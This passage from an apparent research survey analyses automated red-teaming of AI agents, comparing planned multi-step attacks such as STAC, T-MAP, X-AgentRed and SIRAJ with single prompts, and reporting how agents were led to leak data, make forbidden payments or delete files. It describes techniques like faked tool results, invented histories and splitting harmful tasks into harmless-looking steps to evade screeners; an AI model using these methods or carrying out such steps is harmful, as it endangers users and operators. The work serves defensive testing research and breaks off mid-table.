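3. The validity checks accept or reject it.
4. The program discards the earlier tests, inserts the final attack and lets the target carry on with its task.
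5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target carries out the malicious goal, and the target earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
6. Both models update.

When a target learns to resist one approach, GPT-Red's success rate dips until GPT-Red finds another. Self-play also helps with scarce rewards because the targets become harder to beat gradually, as the attacker improves.

When trained against only one target, early versions of the attacker often settled into a narrow style, as RL-Hammer and PISmith did. OpenAI therefore trained it against many targets that were robust in different ways, so that no single trick would beat them all. In an experiment with nine fixed targets, attacks found for one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Attackers trained against a target that did not learn became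 good at beating it but did worse against others.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether feedback during an attack helps more than extra attempts. Given the same number of runs of the target, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each run than when it made independent attempts, and the advantage tended to grow with the number of runs. Because the number of runs was equal, this is better evidence for the value of feedback than most comparisons between adaptive and ready-made attacks.

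#### Comparison with human red-teamers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in attacking GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a 2025 public challenge in indirect prompt injection. These scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the challenge scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

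Some of this gap exists because GPT-Red could practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test its drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues also caution that the scenarios were fixed in advance, and that people may think of new scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

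In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 could both try out their drafts, so the comparison isolates the effect of training. Each tried to make a Codex agent running on GPT-5.4 mini leak data in ten tasks that were new to both attackers. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. As with AutoInject, training made the most difference on the hardest cases.

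GPT-Red also attacked a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent, practised on a simulated copy, and then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

#### The robustness of GPT-5.6

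OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. The company had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red on the scenarios of the 2025 challenge | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
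| Human-written attacks from the same challenge | None succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%; GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2% |
| Indirect injections of kinds held out of its training | GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |

The figure of under 4% is not directly comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, because the lower figure is an average over attempts and the higher one is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack.

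The last row is the best guide to how GPT-5.6 would handle unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. Grading errors account for some of the remaining failures, but GPT-5.6 was clearly less robust in this test than one would expect from the 0.05% figure.

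A model can also resist attacks by refusing many legitimate requests. OpenAI checked and found that this did not explain GPT-5.6's gains, and that the model's general abilities were unaffected.

GPT-Red's low success rates against GPT-5.6 are also limited evidence of that model's robustness, because GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 to resist its attacks. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test. CAISI's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that attacks developed for a particular model can succeed much more often.

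### One input that sets off many steps

These attackers make many attempts during training, but the finished attack is usually a single planted text or a few edited files. GPT-Red's test runs are practice, and the program discards them before the final attack. AutoInject formally treats its attack as a sequence of actions, but each action adds the next piece of a word to one text, so the attacker learns to order words rather than requests to an agent.

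A single input can cause harm that takes many steps, because the target agent does the planning. Once the agent accepts a malicious task, it works out the necessary tool calls as it would for any other task. The attacker only has to get the agent to accept the task, and may not know what steps the agent will take. But to destroy the patent application, the attacker had to know that creating an archive would make a later deletion look safe. An attacker trained to write single inputs has no reason to learn this.

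The two approaches therefore test different weaknesses. A trained attacker rigorously tests whether outside text can redirect an agent. Its goals are usually openly harmful, such as leaking a password or deleting a directory, so its results are weak evidence about compositional failures. An agent that never acted on instructions in tool results would resist most of these attacks but could still destroy the patent application, because all three requests in that example came from the user.

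GPT-Red is a partial exception because, in some of its training scenarios, it steers the target through several turns of conversation before making the harmful request. These scenarios are closer to Crescendo than to a chain of tool calls, because the reward depends on how harmful the target's written answer is. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, and they plan to extend it.

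All of these attackers also trained against one agent at a time, so their results do not show whether reinforcement learning could teach an attacker to target several cooperating agents with separate inputs, as in the applications that ATAG models. Such training would be harder because rewards would be scarce. If an untrained attacker needed three inputs to work in succession, and each worked 10% of the time, only one attempt in 1,000 would earn a reward.

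## Whether planned attacks find what single prompts miss

The main argument for planning attacks on AI agents is that it uncovers failures that ordinary testing overlooks. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Some failures appear only over several steps.
2. Single-prompt tests do not reach those failures.
3. Planned attacks do reach them.
4. Planning makes the difference, rather than extra tries or better access to the target.

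Published tests show that planned attacks can find multi-step failures, but also that a single prompt often finds the same ones. Few of these tests separate the effect of planning from the effects of extra tries and better access.

### Failures that need several steps

The deleted patent application proves that single prompts can miss failures, because the last request does no harm unless the others came first. Only experiments can show how much these failures matter in testing.

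In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying audit records or tampering with invoices. They gave agents each task either whole or as a series of separate subtasks, six on average. The agents often refused the whole tasks but seldom the subtasks, and in many cases they completed the attacker's goal. Three screening models, given each subtask on its own, rated about 97% of the subtasks harmless.

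Even a screener that flagged only 3% of subtasks at random would flag at least one part of about 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶). Evading detection may not be the only reason split tasks succeed more often, since Kothamasu and colleagues point out that agents complete short subtasks more reliably than long tasks. Because the researchers designed every task to need several steps, their benchmark cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere.

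Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, used attacks written by people competing for prize money. The contestants tried to talk an agent at a simulated bank into making payments that its rules did not allow. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks on 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, sending either the attacker's whole series of messages or only the final one. A program counted the transfers that took place, so the main results did not depend on a judge's opinion. Uchibeke's company develops a payment check that the paper also evaluates, but it was not used in the runs compared here.

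At the three levels of the contest where the agent could pay only approved recipients, the final message alone led to 10 forbidden transfers in 39,324 runs, while the whole series led to 130 in 37,518. Of those 130, 111 came from one group of 103 attempts in which the attacker had written a fake tool result into the conversation so that the agent seemed to have already verified the recipient. This trick worked on seven of the 14 models. Outside this group, the whole series led to 19 forbidden transfers and the final message alone led to 9.

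The contest therefore provides one clear example of an attack that needs its earlier messages, but little evidence that longer attacks generally work better. This attack is multi-turn but not compositional, because paying a forbidden recipient breaks the rules regardless of what came before. Uchibeke's payment check, which examines only the payment and not the conversation, stopped every such transfer.

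### What one prompt can already reach

Single-prompt tests can find some multi-step failures, since one request was enough to set off the leak of customer data to board members' devices. They seem more likely to miss failures where the harm depends on several separate inputs, as with the three work tickets in MOSAIC-Bench.

Even then, direct requests may find most of the failures. Li, Yu and colleagues gave six models the same 365 harmful goals, once as a direct request and once as a series of messages. The series raised the success rate by 16 percentage points on average, with gains ranging from 8.8 points on DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On DeepSeek-v3.2 the series worked 88.6% of the time, which implies that direct requests worked about 80% of the time and would have found most of that model's failures.

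This comparison is fairer than most in one respect, because the longer attack had no extra tries or feedback. A language model wrote each series in advance without trying it on the target. But the series was written to hide its purpose and the direct request was not, so a disguised single request might have narrowed the gap.

Making an attack longer also seems to help by itself. In a test of 70 tasks on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Li, Yu and colleagues inserted simple, unrelated tasks between the steps of an attack, and the success rate rose. Splitting the harmful task into more steps raised it further. Since the unrelated tasks were not part of any plan, a tester who compares long planned attacks with short unplanned ones will attribute some of the effect of length to planning.

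The age of the single prompts also affects the comparison. Developers may already have trained a model to resist older prompts, which would give a new planned attack an advantage. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024), an early study of simulated users and agents, found that agents running on GPT-4 Turbo were more likely to behave unsafely in multi-turn conversations than in response to single prompts from two published collections. The pattern did not hold for a third collection, which was released after the model.

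### How STAC builds an attack

STAC, which produced the patent example, is the most thorough attempt to automate compositional attacks on agents. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and UC Berkeley released it in September 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. It works in four stages:

1. A language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls that ends in harm. It starts from one of ten known ways in which agents fail, such as ignoring an implied risk, and every call except the last must look harmless.
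2. A verifier runs each call in the test environment and repairs any that do not work.
3. Another model writes user messages that would naturally lead to every call except the last. These messages, with the calls and their results, become the agent's conversation history.
4. A planner gets up to three messages to make the real agent carry out the last call, and adapts each message to the agent's previous reply.

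A judge then scores the outcome, and an attack counts as a success only if it fully achieves the harmful goal. In the main tests, the attacker knows the agent's tools, the data the agent can reach and the starting state. GPT-4.1 plans and verifies the chains, carries out the final attack and judges the result.

The agent being tested starts with a fake record of having already taken the early steps. Li, He and colleagues argue that a real attacker could fake such a record after taking over an account, or by using software that accepts old message logs. This is a reasonable threat to test, but the success rates measure only whether an agent will take the last step after it appears to have cooperated, not whether it would have taken every step itself.

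STAC generated 483 cases in 66 simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work. About 85% of the chains have only two or three tool calls. Across agents built on eight models, the attacks succeeded on average 80.0% of the time after the planner's first message, 88.9% after the second and 91.2% after the third. The final rate was above 90% for seven of the agents. It was 77.8% for the eighth, which used a small Mistral model, and some of those attacks failed because the model could not complete the task. All eight models are now well behind the leading ones.

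### The full chain against one prompt

For 390 of the cases, Li, He and colleagues also had the planner write a single prompt with the same final goal. This attack had no invented history and only one try.

| Attack | Success rate | Explicit refusals | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAC | 95.1% | 0.5% | 2.8 |
| One prompt with the same goal | 72.8% | 0.5% | 1.0 |

A single prompt thus reached nearly three-quarters of the goals. It succeeded in about 284 cases, and the full method succeeded in about 371. The full method therefore succeeded in between 87 and 106 cases that the single prompt missed, depending on how much the two sets of successes overlap.

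Those cases are gains for a tester, but the full method had three advantages: the invented history, the agent's replies to learn from, and up to three tries. If the single prompt had a 72.8% chance of working on each of three independent tries, it would succeed 98% of the time (1 − 0.272³), more often than the full method did. The true figure would be lower because cases that resist one try tend to resist later ones, as CAISI's repeated attacks showed. Only a test that gives the single prompt three tries could show how much of the gap would remain.

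Some of the full method's advantage over the single prompt would probably remain if each had only one try. On GPT-4.1, the full method succeeded with its first message in 87.4% of all 483 cases, about 15 points above the single prompt's rate. The two rates come from different sets of cases, so the gap is only a rough estimate of what the invented history adds.

Extra tries matter more against a better-defended agent. When Li, He and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of every tool call, the attack success rate on the first message fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but it rose to 86.7% by the third message. A tester who sent only one message would have greatly overestimated the defence.

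Li, He and colleagues conclude from the comparison that spreading the attack over several harmless-looking steps is critical for getting past an agent's safety mechanisms. The refusal rates do not fit this explanation. The single prompt failed in 27.2% of cases, but agents explicitly refused only 0.5% of the time under either attack, so nearly all of the single prompt's failures had another cause. The agent may have lacked information or conditions that the history supplied, or it may have needed a second attempt.

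The comparison also doesn't measure how much planning might help a tester think of attacks. The single prompt used a goal that STAC had already found, including the exact tool call that would cause the harm. A tester without STAC would have had to discover that goal first. The 22-point gap therefore measures only how much the chain helps to carry out a known attack.

Li, He and colleagues also compare STAC with two other multi-turn methods. The method that Li, Yu and colleagues used for their benchmark succeeded 53.2% of the time, and X-Teaming, an attack designed for chat models, succeeded 61.5% of the time. Both did worse than the single prompt, so sending more messages does not guarantee a higher success rate.

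These two rates are weak evidence about which planner is better, because the conditions differed. The benchmark method ran on its own 124 cases. It planned from descriptions of the tools without running them, and some of its attacks required tools that did not exist. X-Teaming used a different judge, and its agents could make only one tool call per message. STAC checks that each step works before using it, which plausibly helps, but these figures do not isolate the effect of that check.

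### Real tools and less knowledge

In another test, Li, He and colleagues connected an agent running on GPT-4.1 to a real file system and web browser. The attacker saw only descriptions of the tools and had to find out what files and data existed. In one version of the attack, the planner had a chain that STAC had prepared and checked in advance, and in the other it had only the harmful goal and had to improvise.

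The paper reports that, on 32 matched tasks, attacks succeeded 35.5% of the time with prepared chains and 12.5% without them. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of planning, because the same planner attacked the same agent both times. But 35.5% of 32 is not a whole number, and the paper's appendix lists 139 scenarios for the prepared attacks, so only the 12.5% (four successes) clearly refers to the 32 tasks. Over a full set of 356 tasks, attacks without prepared chains succeeded 21.1% of the time. Prepared chains probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

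Part of the benefit may also come from having access to the real tools before the attack. STAC's verifier ran every call on them in advance and could not get about 10% of the chains it tried to work. The improvising planner did not test its calls beforehand and had no assurance that its goal was achievable.

The results also depended on the judge. The main judge counted 35.5% of the prepared attacks as complete, while a second automatic classifier counted 52.9%. Both counted 12.5% of the improvised attacks on the 32 tasks as complete, so preparation appeared to add 23 percentage points under the main judge and 40 under the second classifier.

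The fall from 95.1% in simulation to 35.5% on real tools suggests that the attacker's knowledge of the environment matters a great deal, although the tasks also changed. But in the simulated tests, telling the planner the exact wording of the agent's defensive instructions lowered its success rate by 7 to 10 points. The planner began to argue against the defence instead of letting the conversation lead naturally to the last step, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

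### T-MAP: one prompt with feedback

Unlike STAC, *T-MAP* (March 2026) makes every attack a single prompt, but it uses the results of earlier runs to write each new one. The researchers tested it in five environments, where an agent could run code, use Slack, use Gmail, browse the web or manage files. The main target was an agent running on GPT-5-mini.

The program sorts attacks into a grid of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack, and keeps the best prompt found so far in each of the 64 cells. In each round, a language model works out why a prompt in one cell succeeded and why a prompt in another failed, then uses this diagnosis to write a new prompt for the second cell. The agent runs on the new prompt, and a judge decides whether that prompt should replace the old one.

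The program also records which tool calls successfully led to which others, and uses this record to write new prompts. The record is a kind of attack graph, but the program builds it from past attempts instead of from hand-written rules.

The table shows averages over the five environments. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carried out the whole harmful task with its tools.

| Method | Refused | Successful |
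|---|---|---|
| One untested prompt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Repeated independent prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% |
| Refining each prompt after its own failures | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary evolution, which adapts prompts that worked in other cells | 23.1% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP, which also learns from the tool calls | 12.5% | 57.8% |

All the methods except the first had 300 prompts per environment, or nearly five per cell. Repeated independent prompts reached only 10.0%, so extra tries explain little of T-MAP's success. T-MAP's 25-point lead over ordinary evolution is good evidence that a detailed record of the agent's actions is useful.

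Another test removed parts of the system. Without the record of tool calls, the success rate fell from 58.4% to 45.7%, and the share of attacks that ended in a tool error rose from 11% to 20%. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much an attacker gains from knowing which tool calls can follow one another. It supports planning, even though the resulting attack is a single prompt.

Two features of the test favour T-MAP. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so any prompts it wrongly scored as successful would have been kept by the search and counted as successes. The judge's scores did correlate fairly well with those of human reviewers (0.83 on 96 runs). T-MAP also uses more computation per prompt, so giving each method the same number of prompts gives T-MAP more computation in total.

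*T-MAP* complicates the case against single prompts, which succeeded far more often when the program writing them learned from earlier runs. With the same number of prompts, the success rate was 57.8% with this feedback and 10.0% when the program wrote each prompt independently. Comparing a planned series of messages with one untested prompt changes both the number of inputs and the use of feedback, so it can't show which one caused a difference in results. GPT-Red, which beat human red-teamers after practising on its target, also submitted only one final attack in each scenario.

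But T-MAP and STAC test different weaknesses. GPT-5-mini refused 88% of the untested prompts in *T-MAP*, which suggests that most of them looked harmful, so much of the search went into getting past refusals. The agents in the STAC comparison almost never refused, because the requests looked like routine work. T-MAP's success is strong evidence that single prompts can set off harmful sequences of actions, but only weak evidence that they can expose harm that comes from combining individually acceptable steps.

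### What a fair comparison would hold equal

To show that planning itself finds more failures, a test would have to give the planned attack and the single-prompt attack the same goal, target and number of runs. Both attackers would need the same knowledge of the tools and data, and the same chance to revise after a failure. The same judge would have to score both, preferably by checking what changed in the environment. The tester should then rerun the best attacks, since a search that keeps its best result will sometimes keep one that succeeded by chance.

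Research on chat models has gone further in this direction. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) roughly equalizes the number of queries by allowing multi-turn attacks five messages in one conversation and one single-prompt method five queries to improve its prompt.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, show how much budgets and judges can distort a comparison. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. They first used each method's own budget and judge, then limited every method to ten exchanges, and finally also required three judges to agree. The success rates against GPT-5 were:

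| Attack | Own budget and judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

The two attacks that looked strongest in the first column fell behind the one that looked weakest there.

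The same study also tests whether planning adds anything beyond repetition. X-Teaming plans a different strategy for each attempt, while Crescendo follows the same general approach each time. When the researchers gave both methods the same rules for revising and restarting, Crescendo found most of its successes within a few attempts, and X-Teaming only caught up later. Repeating one good strategy with random variation was as effective as planning many. This result may not carry over to agents, because a chain of tool calls may fail completely if one step is missing, whereas a second strategy in a chat is just another way of asking.

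Other research on chat models is mixed. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single hostile prompts on the same harmful goals, allowing one attempt each, and the conversations exposed more failures. *M2S* (2025) rewrote human experts' multi-turn attacks as single prompts and reports that this bridges the gap between multi-turn and single-prompt attacks. If so, much of the strength of those conversations came from their content, which did not need to be spread over several turns.

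The best-controlled comparison for agents suggests that sending several messages adds little. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model to talk a larger agent into tool calls that it would normally refuse. One version of the attacker could send a single message, and another could send up to three. Both versions had the same tasks and target, and a program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden calls. The highest success rate during training was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three.

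Both versions of the attacker settled on one short message of about 70 tokens, roughly 50 words, even though the version with three messages could have learned to build up an attack gradually. Training made far more difference than the number of messages. On 41 difficult tasks that the attacker had not trained on, the trained model succeeded 67.0% of the time and an untrained model told to attack succeeded 1.7% of the time. Each made 100 attempts per task. Nellessen and Kachman conclude that complex planning across turns was unnecessary in their setting.

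That conclusion may not hold outside their setting. They chose tasks that the agent refused when an attacker asked directly, such as revealing a customer's personal data. A single request for such a task is already harmful, so the attacker only has to get past the refusal. This differs from an attack in which an archive must exist before the attacker can ask for a bulk deletion. The main target was also a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the trained attacker almost never succeeded against some other models.

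*Helpful to a Fault* provides evidence that planned attacks do find failures that single prompts miss. Its program, STING, plans an illegal task step by step, then questions an agent one phase at a time, adapting its follow-up messages to the replies. Agents completed substantially more of the illegal tasks under STING than when they received single prompts, and also more than under multi-turn attacks adapted from chat research. The second comparison is more informative because both methods sent several messages, and the plan was one of the main differences between them. The study also tracks how many attacks have succeeded by each turn, which would let other researchers compare methods after the same number of turns.

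The table collects the comparisons on agents that come closest to a fair test of one input against several.

| Comparison | One input | Several inputs | What remained unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues, 390 STAC cases | 72.8% | 95.1% | Tries, feedback and the invented history |
| Li, Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-v3.2 | About 80% | 88.6% | Only the series hid its purpose |
| Jiang and colleagues, task injection on GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | Feedback and rewriting |
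| Uchibeke, forbidden transfers | 10 in 39,324 runs | 130 in 37,518 runs | The single message was written to follow others |
| Nellessen and Kachman, peak in training | 73.1% | 77.4% | The single message could be longer |

Attacks with several inputs did better than single prompts in all five comparisons in the table, so using several inputs probably helps. But the gain was smallest in the only comparison where both attackers could learn from the target and optimise their messages. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of planning, because each changes the number of inputs and none compares a planned series with an unplanned one of the same length. It is plausible that planning explains the gain for compositional failures, but this is still unproven.

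### New failures or higher success rates

A method can raise the success rate without finding any new kind of failure, because one good idea that works on many models can produce most of the successes. Uchibeke's runs without the payment check produced 140 forbidden transfers, but only 24 of the 790 contest sessions at those levels produced any, and 67 of the transfers came from a single session.

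STAC and T-MAP can't easily discover new categories of failure, because people supplied the categories. STAC starts each chain from one of ten failure types from earlier research, and Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit its ability to find new ones. T-MAP fills in a fixed grid of harms and attack styles. Both can still find new examples within those categories, which is useful to a developer who didn't know that a particular set of tools allowed those failures.

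The T-MAP paper also counts the different sequences of tool calls that led to success. The average per environment was 1.2 for untested prompts, 12.8 for ordinary evolution and 21.8 for T-MAP. T-MAP found 1.7 times as many sequences as ordinary evolution, but its success rate was also 1.8 times as high, so it may have found more sequences simply because it succeeded more often. Different sequences can also exploit the same weakness, for example when they differ only in whether the agent looks up a contact before or after reading a file.

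Better evidence of variety comes from a test in which the researchers gave the agent tools from two or three servers at once, so that an attack could combine them. Of the distinct sequences that T-MAP found, 46% used more than one server, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods. A higher success rate alone would not raise this share. Learning from tool calls seems to have led the search towards sequences that simpler methods rarely tried.

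Severity scores also do not establish whether planned attacks find failures that single prompts miss. DREAM's factor of 4.8, for instance, comes from adding up the scores of successive steps, so a chain of familiar failures can reach a high total.

A more useful measure for a developer would be the number of different fixes needed to prevent the failures a method finds. To measure what planning adds, a tester would give a single-prompt attack the same number of runs at each failure found by planning, and keep only the failures that the single prompts never reached. The tester would then group these by the fix that would prevent them and count the groups. If one rule, such as asking the user before any bulk deletion, would prevent fifty of these failures, they would count as one weakness. No published study of AI agents seems to have made such a count.

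## What limits the number and length of chains that can be tested

An agent with 20 tools can make 67,368,400 sequences of two to six tool calls (20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ + 20⁶). At one minute per test, trying each once would take 128 years. Testers therefore run only a tiny fraction of these chains, usually short ones, and cannot tell how many failures they have missed.

### How fast the number of chains grows

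About 95% of those sequences have six calls, and allowing a seventh would add another 1.28 billion. The count covers only which tools the agent calls and in what order. If each tool had ten plausible sets of arguments, the agent would have 200 options at every step and 64 trillion sequences of six calls. Many differently worded requests could lead to each sequence. The same kind of growth caused the state explosion in attack graphs and made exact POMDP solutions impractical for large networks.

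Permissions rule out some sequences. An agent that may use only 15 of the 20 tools has 12.2 million possible sequences, 82% fewer than an agent that may use all 20. Preconditions rule out far more. If only three of the 20 tools could sensibly follow any given tool, 7,260 sequences would remain, and a tester could run them all in five days.

Real agents can have many more tools. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta that plans attacks across 30 simulated services with 914 tools. A language model lists what each tool requires, what it changes and what harm it could do. The program then connects two tools if an effect of one can meet a requirement of the other. For example, it can connect a tool that creates a document to one that shares documents, because sharing requires an existing document.

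This left 29,367 connections, about 3.5% of all ordered pairs, so each tool leads to 32 others on average. If the connections were evenly spread, the number of six-tool paths would fall from about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 31 billion. That is still far too many to run, so the program samples paths by starting from a tool that could do the chosen harm and working backwards.

### What pruning can wrongly discard

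Pruning by data type discards a chain if its tools do not pass data to each other directly, as when one tool writes a file that another reads much later. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a program that also follows connections through shared files and database records. Such a search could still miss cases in which a web page influences an agent's decision without supplying any data for the next call.

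Pruning by precondition can miss steps that affect the model's decisions but that no tool requires. In the example of the lost patent application, the archive made deleting the original look reasonable, but the software could have deleted the original without it. A graph of each tool's preconditions would therefore give no reason to make the archive first.

Permissions can also change during an attack. A tester who removes every forbidden tool at the start will miss chains in which an early step obtains a credential or changes an access setting.

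A missing requirement in the graph is easier to correct than a missing connection. If a step in X-AgentRed fails because the graph omitted a requirement, such as logging in, the program adds the requirement and rebuilds the earlier steps. Of the scenarios repaired this way, 15.5% ended in confirmed harm, close to the 18.0% for randomly sampled paths. But if the program wrongly leaves out a connection, the mistake will usually go unnoticed because no test uses that connection. DREAM reduces this risk by lowering the score of a step with missing information instead of excluding it, which makes the search larger.

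### Why long chains are hard to confirm

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, a six-step chain succeeds about 53% of the time and a ten-step chain about 35%. At 70% per step, those rates fall to about 12% and 3%.

Published chains are mostly short. The instructions for STAC's chain generator required at least a third of its chains to have four or more calls, but only 15% of the 483 finished chains did, and just 15 chains had five or more. The checking stage may have contributed, since it can restructure a chain that does not run. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only verified chains may favour attacks that are easy to carry out.

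STAC also avoids much of the difficulty by giving the agent an invented record of the early steps. When Jung and colleagues ran STAC's attacks with the agents carrying out every step themselves, 10.5% of the scenarios ended in confirmed harm, compared with an average of 91.2% in the original tests. Jung and colleagues also used newer models, different tools and stricter judging, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from running the early steps live.

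Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also underestimate a chain's chance of success. Jung and colleagues' successful attacks had a median of eight or nine planned steps, depending on the model, and length alone did not consistently predict harm. An agent can retry a failed call, and the attacker can send another message. Some planned steps may be unnecessary. In one 12-step example, an agent collects a customer's payment, order and support details and posts them to a Slack channel that an outside company can read. It would still leak private data if it skipped several of the lookups.

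Stopping a test early to save money would miss most of these failures. The judges found evidence of harm in 19.2% of X-AgentRed's scenarios over the whole run, but in only 1.1% during the first turn.

Longer tasks also tend to give less consistent results. *ARIA* (2026), a study of automated testing for car infotainment systems, reports five runs of each of six scenarios. Tasks of one to three steps gave the same result every time, while tasks of more than seven steps were less consistent. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped before reaching a verdict.

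### How many runs a chain needs

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. The score for a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the model's sampling randomness to zero did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different approaches to the task.

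One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five. As with CAISI's repeated attacks, some cases were much harder than others, but on more than a third of the tasks the agent succeeded in some tries and failed in others.

If an attack chain works 20% of the time, a tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. One success shows that the chain can work but gives almost no information about how often it does.

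Some of the largest studies of planned attacks rely on single runs. Li, He and colleagues call their STAC results "single-run point estimates" and advise caution about small differences between defences. Jung and colleagues also ran each configuration once.

Other researchers repeat part of their work. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports three runs of selected tests. The standard deviation of the attack success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two single runs of such tests may be due to chance. *Divide and Inject* (2026) reports three repeats of the whole search for an attack on each of four models. The success rates had standard deviations of up to 5.8 points, but the same method had the higher average on all four models.

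CAISI repeated each of its attacks 25 times, and *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports 50 runs for each injection. Every run started in a fresh container, so nothing carried over between runs. But the 1,200 runs covered only two malicious tasks. A tester limited to 1,000 runs could try 1,000 chains once each, which is better for finding failures, or 20 chains 50 times each, which is better for measuring how often failures occur.

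A chain's measured success rate also depends on how repeated runs are summarized. If a chain works in three of five runs and a tester picks two of the five at random, there is a 90% chance that at least one worked and a 30% chance that both did. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses an "at least one" measure, while *DUMA-Bench* (2026) includes one that requires every trial to succeed. The "at least one" measure is closer to the real risk when an attacker can keep trying.

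### SIRAJ

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to make tests more varied and the attacker cheaper to run. The system first selects what to test, then works on making each attack succeed.

A language model writes the test cases from a list of an agent's tools and a broad risk, such as leaking private information. For each risk, it lists six specific outcomes, such as leaking a password, and writes five cases for each outcome. It has access to the cases already written for that outcome, and each new one must involve a different sequence of tools or a different hostile element in the agent's surroundings. This produced 1,920 cases for 16 agents with four risks each.

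Each set of 30 cases contained 28.4 different planned tool sequences on average, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote all 30 independently. Zhou and colleagues also report 2.5 times as many distinct risk outcomes. An existing benchmark had 5.8 sequences for each combination of agent and risk, but it contained only 429 cases. When Zhou and colleagues randomly cut their own collection to 429 cases, it had 6.6 sequences per combination. Most of their advantage over the benchmark therefore came from writing more tests.

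In the second stage, an attacking model rewrites each case up to three times, using the record of what the agent did. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, did this well but was expensive. Zhou and colleagues had it divide its reasoning into four parts: understanding the test, explaining earlier failures, choosing tactics and working out how to apply them. They then trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 1,950 of DeepSeek-R1's successful attempts, and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

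The table shows how often each attacker succeeded within three rounds on cases that the agent had at first refused:

| Attacker | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.9% | 25.5% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with four-part reasoning | 50.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained (SIRAJ) | 49.7% | 54.3% | 64.3% |

Training roughly doubled the small model's success rate, bringing it level with the large one. The trained model also wrote only about a third as much text as DeepSeek-R1. This is good evidence that an attacker that needs little compute can replace one that needs much more for this kind of test. But many of the requests were openly risky, so the results mainly concern overcoming refusals rather than combining harmless steps.

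A successful attack also does not always confirm the chain that the tester planned. When attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded, the agent carried out the whole planned sequence only 63.5% of the time.

### The cost of each confirmed failure

Few studies report the cost of finding a failure, and those that do count different things. Jung and colleagues counted the calls to language models needed to prepare attacks. They compared X-AgentRed with STAC and with TRACE, a method that splits a harmful task into subtasks and revises its prompts after each response. Each method had 1,000 scenarios, spread over four target models. Dividing the calls by the failures gives the last column:

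| Method | Preparation calls per scenario | Confirmed failures | Preparation calls per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 22 | 192 | 115 |
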